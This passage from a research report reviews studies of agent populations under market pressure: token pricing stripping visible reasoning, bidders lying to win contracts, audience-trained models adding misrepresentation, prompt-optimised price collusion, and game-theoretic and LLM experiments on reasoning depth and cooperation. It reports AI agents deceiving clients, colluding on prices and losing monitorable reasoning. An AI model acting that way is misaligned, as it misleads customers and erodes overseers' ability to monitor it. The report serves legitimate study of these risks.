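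An obvious remedy is to charge agents for both tokens and errors. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test this, but their averages allow a rough estimate of how large the fine for errors would need to be. Suppose each token costs 1 unit. The agents at the end of the accuracy market write 283 more tokens per answer than those at the end of the token market and make 84 fewer mistakes per hundred answers, so they come out ahead only if the fine per error is above 283 / 0.84, or about 337 units. A smaller fine would still favour the silent agents, even though the market would nominally reward accuracy. A market can also fine only the errors that someone detects, so if customers caught half of them, the fine would have to be twice as large.

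### What happened to visible reasoning

The agents inherit prompts written in plain English, so anyone can read what evolved. Prompts from the last rounds of the accuracy market contain instructions to work step by step, double-check calculations and "think out loud". Those from the token market include "You are a silent calculator", "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory". The model that rewrote the prompts wasn't told that tokens cost money. By chance, it sometimes wrote a terser prompt, and the agents with those prompts lasted longer.

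Besides helping agents avoid wrong answers, written reasoning lets people check what the agents are doing. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors which read a model's reasoning detect misbehaviour better than monitors which see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. A market that charges for tokens therefore charges for text that overseers need.

In the arithmetic market, the loss of reasoning was easy to notice because accuracy collapsed. If an agent could do its task equally well without writing out its reasoning, selection for low cost would remove that reasoning, and users might notice only a smaller bill. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real systems charge for tokens or limit them, so some pressure in this direction is already normal.

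### Selection or drift?

The control measures mutation bias. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) studies this kind of bias in chains of language models, where each model rewrites the previous one's text. A bias too small to detect in one rewrite can add up over many, and texts that start out different may converge on similar versions, known as attractors.

In the arithmetic experiment, the control's rise in accuracy has a p-value of 0.039, which is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) After correction for the experiment's twelve tests, the p-value is 0.117, which is above the threshold.

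In the token market, accuracy fell 27 percentage points from its starting level but ended 57 points below the control, so selection probably had to overcome an upward drift and had a larger effect than that fall suggests. The accuracy market's lead over the control may also understate the effect of selection, because the control replaced 50 agents per run and the accuracy market only about 19, and more replacements mean more rewriting and so more room for drift. The accuracy market's increase in token use, from 312 to 443, was not significantly larger than the control's, so selection may have had little to do with it.

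The family trees also have to be compared with the control, where chance alone cut the 20 founding lineages to fewer than 7 because some agents left no copies. The token market replaced almost exactly as many agents per round as the control did, but in eight of its ten runs every final agent descended from a single founder, which happened in none of the control runs. A sweep like this could also spread other unrewarded traits, because the rest of the winning founder's prompt is copied along with its terseness, at least until a rewrite removes it.

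These results come from one model and one kind of task, and Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted some settings in a pilot, including the instruction for rewriting prompts. The agents never trade or communicate, so the experiment can't show how they would respond to one another. Because they also don't know the payment rules, they can't scheme. The token market still produced agents that collected payment for useless answers. This resembles what Hendrycks calls selfishness, though none of the agents was pursuing its own interest.

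### Competitive pressure without a population

In other experiments, language models adapted to competitive pressure without selection, that is, without some agents leaving more copies than others. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had agents rewrite their own instructions after bidding for contracts. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models on the approval of a simulated audience. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) used one language model to improve the guidance that two competing sellers shared.

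| Experiment | What changes | What counts as success | Do agents see their results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | The mix of prompts in a population | Staying solvent and making a profit | No |
| Ying and colleagues | One agent's own instructions | Winning the contract | Yes |
| El and Zou | A model's weights | Votes from an audience | Only through training |
| Tian | Guidance that both sellers receive | The sellers' profits | Yes |

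### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Ying and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's business. In one, the client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget. GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders say. A second copy of GPT-4o compares their statements with the facts and counts the falsehoods.

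After a session, an agent learns whether it won, reads the client's feedback and rewrites its strategy. It does this only once. In the version whose instructions neither allowed nor forbade lying, the six models changed as follows:

| | Before the rewrite | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Sessions with at least one falsehood** | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| **Turns that contained a falsehood** | 36–64% | 48–78% |
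| **Contracts won** | 2–10% | 20–48% |

All three measures rose for all six models, but the agents were already lying in most sessions before they had adapted to anything. Competition made existing deception more frequent rather than making honest agents deceptive.

The rise in contracts won is hard to interpret. The client's instructions were to name one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%. Before the rewrite, the published rates add up to at most 12%. The experiment also lacked a control in which agents rewrote their instructions without feedback on their results. A language model that revises a sales strategy may well make bolder claims each time, whether or not the last ones worked.

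Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they had one agent revise its approach once, which doesn't test that claim. A test would add a few honest agents to a population of deceivers and measure whether the honest agents spread.

A smaller test with three models and ten scenarios gives more direct evidence about honesty. Some agents received advice to win without lying, on the grounds that getting caught would ruin their reputation. With this advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, though about 40% of its turns still contained a falsehood. Strategies that agents had developed under advice to deceive worked better in nine scenarios they hadn't seen. Gemini and Qwen won every contract with them, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67%. This makes sense in a market where nobody can check a claim, because a dishonest bidder can promise whatever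 the client asks for without having to find a real advantage in each new case, as an honest bidder must.

The results could change if lies had consequences. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put simulated sellers under financial pressure and compared a market that had only reputation scores with one that also had warrants, which back up a seller's claims. With warrants, deception was close to zero when sellers faced higher platform fees or a debt crisis, but in a price war it was about as common as with reputation scores alone.

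Not every kind of pressure has a visible effect. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested whether agents sent more misleading messages after three days of falling revenue and did not detect an increase. The estimate is too imprecise to tell us much, since the true effect could be anything from a large decrease in the odds of a misleading message to more than a doubling.

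### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou changed the models themselves. They took two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had them write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people with different biographies chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version. In the variant below, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The figures are the percentages of messages that GPT-4o flagged, before and after training:

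| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates went up, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product information didn't mention silicone. The audience voted for appealing messages and couldn't tell which claims were false, so false claims could become more common wherever appealing messages tended to contain them. The token market was similar in this respect.

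But most of the increases are small. El and Zou report a 39.6% rise in misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches, or about 13 pitches out of 1,024 instead of 9. The trained Qwen won only 50.5% of its sales contests against the untrained version, so the extra false claims gained it almost nothing. The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where disinformation nearly tripled and the trained model won 57.5% of contests.

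When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic facts, misrepresentation and populism rose again. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages. That second comparison, like Pilgrim and colleagues' control, would show how much of the change comes from training a model on its own writing.

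The gain in persuasiveness carries over to real people. In 925 comparisons, human raters preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, close to the result with the simulated audience. But the raters only read descriptions, whereas a customer who buys the watch case will find out what it is made of and can leave a bad review.

### Sellers that share advice

In Tian's pricing experiment, two GPT-5.2 agents each sell one product for 30 rounds. They can see each other's prices but not each other's costs or profits, and they can't communicate. Economists compare prices in such a market with a competitive level, at which neither seller could earn more by changing only its own price, and a higher monopoly level, which maximises the sellers' combined profit.

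The agents charged more than the competitive price before any optimisation. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found the same with earlier models. In those experiments, harmless-looking changes to a prompt's wording strongly affected how far prices rose, and the agents' worry about starting a price war was part of the reason.

Tian then had a language model read the records from four markets and rewrite the sellers' shared guidance three times. The final version told them to think about their position relative to the competitor, to avoid matching its price exactly, and to stop experimenting once they had found a profitable range. An earlier version advised them to raise their prices when the competitor's prices drifted upwards. The guidance never mentioned collusion, and the model rewriting it had instructions not to use it to send secret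 messages.

The sellers' total profit didn't change significantly, but they coordinated more steadily. Prices fluctuated less, and each seller's profit moved closer to its share under monopoly pricing. Tian gives a p-value of 0.03 for the difference between the last round of optimisation and the start, which would probably not be significant after correcting for testing all three rounds. At best, the experiment shows more stable collusion, with no evidence that customers paid more than before.

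It is also the weakest example of a trait that nobody rewarded, because the rewriting model's goal was to increase the two sellers' combined profit, and keeping prices high together does that directly. In the token market, by contrast, accuracy had no effect on an agent's income.

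## Does competition favour agents that reason more deeply?

The value of reasoning about an opponent depends on what the opponent does, whereas in the arithmetic market a prompt that made an agent reason was worth the same whatever the other agents did. For example, a bidder who expects a rival to ask for 90 does well to ask for 89, unless the rival anticipates this and asks for 88. Since the early 1990s, economists and biologists have built models to find out whether selection keeps producing deeper reasoners in such situations. In many of these models, it stops after a step or two, even when deeper reasoning carries no penalty.

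### Level-k reasoning

Level-k reasoning ranks agents by how many steps they take when they predict what others will do. A level-0 agent takes none, and in the standard version it picks a move at random. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) traces this version to the economist Rosemarie Nagel's work in 1995. A level-1 agent assumes that everyone else is level 0 and chooses its best response, the move that earns most if the assumption is true. A level-2 agent assumes that everyone else is level 1 and chooses its best response to that, and so on.

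Agents at every level above 0 calculate correctly, but they assume that all the others are exactly one level below them, which is usually false. In a population of level-2 agents, for example, every agent is wrong about all the others. Moving up a level changes what an agent expects but doesn't necessarily make the expectation more accurate.

In the experiments that Mohlin (2009) reviews in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, most people who face an unfamiliar game behave like level 1 or 2 reasoners, and very few like level 3 or above. One explanation is that thinking takes a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Mohlin leaves any penalty for thinking out of his calculations, because any figure for it would be arbitrary, and still finds that shallow reasoners can survive, depending on the game.

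### The traveller's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the traveller's dilemma in 1994. An airline has lost two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each traveller, separately, to name the value. If the claims match, it pays them. If they differ, it pays both travellers the lower amount, plus 2 for the one who claimed less and minus 2 for the other. Suppose the only possible claims are 5, 4, 3 and 2. A traveller then receives:

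| Own claim | Other claims 5 | Other claims 4 | Other claims 3 | Other claims 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **2** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If level-0 agents claim 5, level-1 agents undercut them by claiming 4, level-2 agents claim 3, and level-3 agents claim 2. Level-0 agents earn 5 from one another, but a level-1 newcomer among them earns 6, so level 1 spreads. Once level 1 is common, its members earn only 4 from one another, while a level-2 newcomer earns 5. Level 3 can then replace level 2, because a level-3 newcomer among level-2 agents earns 4 while they earn 3 from one another. Selection favours no deeper reasoning after that, since level-4 agents would also claim 2. The population ends up at level 3, and its average payoff has fallen from 5 to 2.

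The order in which the levels appear matters. A level-3 agent that appears while everyone else is still level 0 claims 2, a choice suited to opponents that don't exist yet, and earns 4, less than the 5 that the others earn.

This ladder also depends on what level 0 does. If level 0 picked one of the four claims at random, a claim of 2 would earn the most on average (3.50), so level 1 would already make the lowest claim.

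Mohlin calls games of this type Machiavellian. A player's best move is always somewhat further along the same scale than the opponent's, until they reach the end. He proves that only agents who reason deeply enough to reach the last move survive in them. His real-life example is a 1970s experiment with chimpanzees. Belle knew where the experimenters had hidden food, and Rock, the dominant chimpanzee, kept taking it from her. She began to sit on the food until he left, so he learned to push her aside and search there. Then she stopped before reaching the food, and he searched a wider area. Eventually she led him to a single piece and ran for the main pile while he took that piece.

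### Hawk-dove

Reasoning one step further than an opponent is less of an advantage in a game where somebody has to give way. In hawk-dove, two players want the same prize, worth 2. A hawk fights for it and a dove yields. Two hawks each win half the time, and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by 3, so each gets (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5 on average. Two doves share the prize.

| | The other plays hawk | The other plays dove |
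|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −0.5 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

Against a level-0 agent that picks at random, hawk earns 0.75 and dove 0.5, so level 1 plays hawk. Level 2 expects a hawk and plays dove, because 0 is better than −0.5. Now suppose that a share p of a population is level 1 and the rest are level 2. Then

level 1 earns 2 − 2.5p, and level 2 earns 1 − p.

Levels 1 and 2 both earn 1/3 when p = 2/3. If level 2's share rises above one third, it earns less than level 1 and its share falls again. Level 3 does no better than level 1, since it expects a dove and plays hawk, as level 1 does.

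Deducting 0.5 from level 2's payoff for its reasoning changes that payoff to 0.5 − p. Level 2 then earns less than level 1 at every value of p below 1, so it dies out. The decline is slow because the gap narrows as level 2 gets rarer. A deduction of 0.25 would leave one sixth of the population at level 2.

Once the level-2 agents have disappeared, everyone plays hawk and earns −0.5 instead of 1/3. Losing the deeper reasoners therefore lowers the population's payoffs here, whereas in the traveller's dilemma their presence lowered them. Selection doesn't necessarily favour the depth of reasoning that is best for the group.

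Mohlin proves that in all games of the hawk-dove type, no population whose members all reason at the same level is stable. In coordination games such as the stag hunt, every level above 0 makes the same move, so one step of reasoning is enough. The same is true of the prisoner's dilemma, where every level above 0 defects. In the published version, *Evolution of theories of mind*, Mohlin (2012) concludes that lower levels coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions. His agents can't choose a new level for each game, so selection depends on their average payoff over all the games they play. A population that mostly plays games where undercutting wins will end up reasoning more deeply than one that mostly plays hawk-dove games.

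Even agents that choose at random can persist. Mohlin constructs a game with three moves in which every reasoner makes the same move, because that move earns a lot against random players. It earns nothing against another reasoner, so random players do better than reasoners when random players are rare. The population settles at 15 random players in every 19 agents. This result requires a variant called the cognitive hierarchy, in which reasoners know the mix of levels below their own but assume that nobody else has reached their level.

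### Ten thousand random games

Conclusions drawn from a handful of famous games may say more about those games than about reasoning. Franke and Galeazzi, in *On the Evolution of Choice Principles*, therefore generated 10,000 games at random, with two to ten moves for each player and payoffs from 0 to 10. Their level 0 is a little cleverer than the usual one, since it holds some arbitrary belief about the opponent and responds to that. The table gives the average payoff of an agent at each level when it plays against level 0, 1 or 2:

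| Agent | Against level 0 | Against level 1 | Against level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 0** | 6.74 | 6.75 | 6.74 |
| **Level 1** | 7.13 | 6.65 | 6.65 |
| **Level 2** | 6.64 | 7.41 | 6.98 |
| **Level 3** | 6.64 | 6.95 | 7.63 |
| **Level 4** | 6.78 | 7.04 | 7.31 |

An agent does best when it reasons exactly one level deeper than everyone else. In a level-0 population, a level-2 agent does slightly worse than one that doesn't reason at all. A level-0 agent among level-1 agents earns more than they do, so selection can also move a population back towards shallower reasoning.

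The first step of reasoning adds only 0.391 to an agent's payoff, about 6% of an average payoff, so only level 0 survives if each extra level carries a larger penalty than that. Franke and Galeazzi also tested agents that minimise regret, the gap between what a move earns and what the best move would have earned. These agents needed only one or two steps of reasoning, and they often beat the payoff maximisers once reasoning carried a penalty.

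The cost of reasoning can also keep a population from settling. In the traveller's dilemma above, a newcomer gains 1 by reasoning one level deeper than the rest of the population, so if each level costs 0.8, each level can still invade the one below. But level-3 agents then earn 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 from one another, while a level-0 agent earns 0 from them and can invade, so no level is stable on its own. If each level costs more than 1, a level-0 population stays at level 0.

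### Opponents who learn

Level-k agents never notice when their opponents act differently from what the agents expected. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, studied agents that do. A level-0 agent tracks how often its opponent makes each choice. A level-1 agent works out what a level-0 opponent will predict, and agents at higher levels must also infer which of the lower levels they are facing. The researchers ran 500 matches of 512 rounds for each pairing of levels 0 to 4, then used the average payoffs in the replicator dynamics.

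In one game, hide-and-seek, one player's gain is the other's loss. Agents died out in order of level, starting with the lowest, and level 4 took over. However, the deeper agents gained less from opponents far below them than from those just below. Devaine and colleagues attribute this to deeper agents considering more kinds of opponent, which makes them slower to learn which kind they face.

In the other game, battle of the sexes, two players gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. The population settled at one third level-1 agents and two thirds level-2 agents, and reasoning more deeply than that gave no further advantage. Two level-1 agents fail to coordinate, but a level-1 agent does very well with a more sophisticated partner, who adapts to it. Two level-2 agents coordinate because they form mistaken but compatible beliefs about each other, with one believing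 that its partner is level 0 and the other that its partner is level 1.

When Devaine and colleagues mixed the two games, level-1 and level-2 agents dominated once the share of coordination games passed a threshold, which was lower when the games were longer. Adding two other kinds of agent changed little. Agents that always played the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, never survived. Reinforcement learners, which repeat actions that were rewarded before, survived only when games lasted about eight rounds or fewer. None of these results involved a penalty for deeper reasoning. However, they depend on the choice of games, and two games are weak evidence for a general claim about competition and cooperation.

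### Mistakes add up

All these agents calculate perfectly. In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) model agents that make mistakes in the centipede game, where perfect reasoning gives poor results. Two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to take 80% of a pot, leaving the rest to the other player. The pot starts at 0.50 and doubles with every pass.

| How the game ends | Player 1 | Player 2 |
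|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at step 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Player 2 takes at step 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Player 1 takes at step 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Player 2 takes at step 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

Player 2 should take at step 4, since 3.20 is more than 1.60. Player 1 can foresee this and should take at step 3. By the same reasoning, player 2 should take at step 2 and player 1 at step 1. Player 1 then gets 0.40 and player 2 gets 0.10. People rarely play this way, and most experimental games end somewhere in the middle.

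Each agent in the model starts with a belief about when others will take, then reasons for up to four steps, usually moving its own choice earlier. At each step it may make an error of one place. With the 19% error rate that best fitted experiments on people, an agent completes two steps without an error 66% of the time and four steps only 43% of the time. In a population of 500, two steps of reasoning became the most common depth and four the least common, even though the model did not penalise reasoning itself. The surviving agents also expected others to wait longer than they actually did, and so took around the middle of the game.

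Lower error rates change the outcome. When agents that took the pot at once competed with optimistic agents that used three steps of reasoning, those that took at once won outright if the error rate was at most 6%, while selection favoured the optimists above 12%. In a version where the pot doesn't grow, agents with little or no reasoning dominated at every error rate that fitted the data.

*Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) then let agents differ in the direction of their mistakes. Optimistic reasoners, whose mistakes lean towards waiting, took over under strong selection, and the strategy of taking at once died out. Two optimists let the pot grow further before one of them takes it. At the 19% error rate, one step of reasoning was enough, while at 6% two steps were most common.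 Under weaker selection, one-step optimists (about 60% of the population) could coexist with agents who didn't reason and held out for the largest payoff (40%).

Both error rates come from fitting the models to human players, so it would be a mistake to read these results as predictions for software. The 2024 result also depends on how agents reason. Lenaerts and colleagues tried three procedures, and under two of them no reasoning or a single step did best. The mechanism probably does carry over to software. If each step of reasoning can go wrong, extra steps have a downside even when the computation itself carries no penalty.

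### New situations

An agent that plays the same game repeatedly doesn't need to understand its opponents, because it can learn what works by trial and error. The economist Dale Stahl made a related point in 1993. As Lenaerts and colleagues summarise it, being right is as good as being smart. An agent that happens to have the right habit does as well as one that worked out the answer, without the effort of reasoning.

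Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, show how novelty favours agents that understand others over agents that found a successful behaviour by luck. They illustrate the difference with vervet monkeys. When a group is losing a fight, one of its members sometimes gives the leopard alarm call, and everybody scatters. The caller may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may once have called by accident and found that it worked. Only a monkey that understands could apply the lesson to a new kind of threat.

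In the simplest version of the model, one player chooses left or right, and a second player then picks one of the two outcomes on that side. The four outcomes come at random from a pool that keeps growing. The first player doesn't know what the second wants. A naive agent treats each game as a separate problem, while a sophisticated one learns second players' preferences by watching which outcomes they choose.

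With 20 outcomes in the pool, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 possible games but only 190 pairs of outcomes, so an agent that learns others' preferences has far less to learn than a naive agent that learns each game separately. Robalino and Robson prove that agents that learn these preferences and respond optimally to them take over the population if the number of games played between one new outcome and the next grows as the size of the pool raised to a power α between 1 and 3. If α is below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast for any agent to keep up, while if it is above 3, naive agents have already met nearly every game. The upper limit is A² − 1 for A moves per turn, so the range widens with more moves.

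The naive agents lose even if they play a game perfectly from the second time they meet it, so the result is stronger than it may look. It also holds when sophistication carries a small penalty, though outside the range the same penalty might favour the naive agents. But the populations are large, so no single player gains by disguising what it wants. Where a few big firms face each other repeatedly, disguise could benefit them, and learning from observed choices would be less reliable. The sophistication involved is also modest. It consists of learning what others want, which is useful well before agents reason about each other's reasoning.

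Knowing what others want can also support cooperation. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers other agents' motives from their actions. It values another agent's payoff in proportion to its confidence that the other follows the same rule. In simulations with ten agents, where every interaction was a new game, it beat both selfish and unconditionally altruistic agents if pairs met at least three times, and average payoffs rose. With fewer meetings, the selfish agents won. This agent differs from its selfish rivals in its values as well as its reasoning, so its success doesn't show what reasoning would achieve on its own.

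### Can an agent respond too well?

An agent can also reason better by responding more reliably to payoffs, without looking further ahead. In the formula for payoff-biased imitation, the number β sets how strongly a difference in payoff affects an agent's choice. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, gave each agent its own β and let selection act on it. Instead of copying peers, each agent compares what its current move earns with what the alternative would earn against the same opponent, and switches with the probability the formula gives. Agents that earn more over many rounds leave more offspring, whose β sometimes differs slightly from the parent's.

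In most prisoner's dilemmas, β rises without limit. With the payoffs from the beginning of this report, an agent cooperates in a share 1/(1 + e^β) of rounds, whatever its partner does. This share is half at β = 0, 12% at β = 2 and less than 1% at β = 5. Each agent earns more by learning more precisely, but as they all do so, the average payoff falls from 1.5 towards 1. β stops at a finite value in games where cheating a cooperator brings only a small gain, because occasional cooperation can then lead the partner to cooperate too.

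Hawk-dove, which Couto and colleagues call the snowdrift game, often gives the opposite result. In one of their examples, the less precise learner (β = 5) earns 0.86 and the more precise one (β = 15) earns 0.52. When both play hawk, the more precise learner is quicker to see that yielding would be better, so it yields more often. In that game, β stops rising at about 5.6. The hawk-dove payoffs used above also fall in the range where β stops rising.

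In stag hunts where defecting is the safer choice, the population splits into one group that learns precisely and another that acts almost at random. The erratic agents sometimes draw their partners into mutual cooperation. When cooperating is safer, precision keeps rising and everyone benefits. Couto and colleagues found the same three patterns in groups of three, though they expect the advantage of imprecision to weaken in larger groups, where one agent has less influence on the others.

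### When opponents can see how an agent reasons

The imprecise hawk gains because its partner adjusts to it. A shallow reasoner can gain in the same way if others recognise it. In a second version of his model, Mohlin lets higher-level agents recognise lower-level ones, but not the reverse. Agents of the same level recognise each other and play the Nash equilibrium.

In the traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 200 and the same bonus of 2, level 1's best response to random claims is 196. Two level-2 agents recognise each other, claim 2 and earn 2 each. Two level-1 agents also earn only 2 each. When a level-2 agent meets a level-1 agent, it expects a claim of 196 and claims 195, so it earns 197 and the level-1 agent earns 193. Each level therefore spreads when the other is common. With just these two levels, the population settles at roughly half and half, with an average payoff of about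 98. If agents couldn't see each other's levels, and deep enough reasoners were present, selection would drive claims down to 2.

Much of this depends on the assumption that agents of the same level play the equilibrium against each other and earn almost nothing. Mohlin tried two other assumptions about such pairs and got similar results. The results also depend on the range of claims. When agents can only claim 2 to 5, a level-2 agent beats level 1 whether it is rare or common, and making levels visible doesn't protect the shallower reasoner.

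Agents that can tell what others want may also be able to mislead them. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2015) assume an extreme form of this ability. A higher-level agent knows exactly what a lower-level opponent wants and can fully control what that opponent expects it to do next. Agents of equal level see each other's preferences, and each extra level reduces an agent's fitness. Preferences evolve along with levels, so an agent may come to want something other than its own payoff.

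In games without coincidental ties between payoffs, Heller and Mohlin find that a population can be stable only if all its members make the moves that maximise their joint payoff, and only if such a move is the best response to itself. The stag hunt meets this second condition. When everyone hunts the stag, a deceiver gains nothing by lying, but the ability to lie still lowers its payoff. If the first step above the lowest cognitive level lowers payoffs only slightly, the only stable population is essentially one in which everyone has the lowest level. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet the condition, because each player can gain by defecting from the best joint outcome, so no population playing it is stable in this version of the model.

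The result depends heavily on equals being able to see each other's preferences. When Heller and Mohlin drop that assumption, any outcome in which each player would do worse by changing only its own move can be stable, including mutual defection. Two copies of the same program might come close to seeing each other's preferences, but products from rival companies probably wouldn't unless their makers arranged it.

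### Four variables

A forecast about a particular population would therefore need at least four pieces of information:

| | Deeper reasoning tends to spread when | It tends to stall when |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of game** | players gain by staying just ahead of each other | they gain by coordinating or by making the other yield |
| **Novelty** | familiar outcomes keep turning up in new combinations | the same games recur, or everything changes too fast to learn |
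| **Cost** | an extra step costs less than it gains | thinking is expensive, or errors build up with each step |
| **Visibility** | opponents can't tell how an agent reasons | opponents recognise a shallow reasoner and adjust to it |

The cost of reasoning matters only relative to the stakes. If an agent spends a few cents on tokens while bidding for a contract worth thousands, that cost is far below any threshold in these models. For assistants that settle thousands of tiny disputes a day over whose request a server handles next, the same few cents could determine whether selection favours deeper reasoning.

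## Do reasoning language models cooperate less, and do they gain by it?

In Mohlin's theory, every agent above level 0 defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Language models allow a rough test of this, because many are available both with and without reasoning. A reasoning model has had extra training to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and some models let users switch this on or off. In experiments from 2025, the reasoning versions usually cooperated less, and sometimes hardly at all. Results from 2026 are more mixed.

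Selection would favour the reasoners only if they earned more than the agents they compete with. A group of only reasoners can earn little even though any one of them would earn a lot among cooperators, so it matters a lot whether an experiment measured the earnings of an all-reasoner group or of a reasoner among cooperators.

### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, first tested GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, in a one-round public goods game. Each of the four players had 100 points, and whatever they put in the pot doubled. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33 when it first had to write out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered the contribution rate by 57.7%.

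They then compared five pairs of models, with 100 trials per game. Their prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs of the first table in this report, multiplied by 100. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In the two punishment games, it can pay 6 points to take 30 away from someone who gave it nothing in return for a gift, or from someone who took points from a third player. The arrows run from the version without reasoning to the version with it:

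| Models | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Contributed, public goods | Share given, dictator game | Punished own partner | Punished on another's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
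| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% | 50% → 10% | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

Reasoning models cooperated less than their non-reasoning counterparts in all fifteen comparisons. The effect on punishment was less consistent. In a sixth game, where the model names the lowest offer it would accept from a partner, DeepSeek's reasoning version set a minimum of 22 points instead of 10, while o1, Gemini and Qwen set lower minimums than their counterparts.

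### The goal that the prompt leaves out

The prompts in Li and Shirado's games explain the rules and say that "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction" are uncertain, but they don't give the model a goal. If the goal is to get as many points as possible for itself in a single round, the model should keep its 100 points, and GPT-4o chose wrongly 96% of the time. It should contribute if the goal is for the group to do well. In one trial that Li and Shirado describe, GPT-4o's fifth and last step was to account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest, a goal that wasn't in the prompt. So the experiment may mainly measure which goal a model assumes once it starts to analyse the game.

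That goal isn't always pure self-interest. In the dictator game, o1 gave away 42 points on average and kept everything in only 16% of trials, whereas a player who cared only about its own points would always keep everything.

The models in each pair also differ in more than reasoning. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models with different training, as are DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Li and Shirado assume that models from the same family share most of their foundations. They suggest that training on exam questions and contests with one winner could make a model treat other games as contests. If so, the defection would come from the training, and the model might defect even when it reasoned very little.

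Comparing the same model with and without reasoning avoids most of this problem. In the public goods game, reasoning lowered the contribution rate from 96% to 33% for GPT-4o and from 64% to 0% for Qwen, but only from 99% to 93% for Claude. DeepSeek V3 contributed only 23% of the time without reasoning. Reasoning can therefore cause defection, but it doesn't always, and models can defect without it. Newer models mostly defect in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reason first, so reasoning can't lower their cooperation much further.

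### Fifteen rounds with rewards and punishments

One-shot games give a model no chance to learn that defection will hurt it later. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game, with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first chooses between two institutions, one of which lets members reward and punish each other. It then decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that institution's pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the members. Every agent also gets another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning institution can use to reward or punish each other. Spending 1 token on a reward gives the recipient 1, and spending 1 on a punishment takes 3 away.

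If everyone contributes everything, each agent earns 52 tokens a round, and if nobody contributes, each earns 40. The first four models below are ordinary ones and the other five are reasoning models. A free rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer:

| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Chose sanctions | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
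| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
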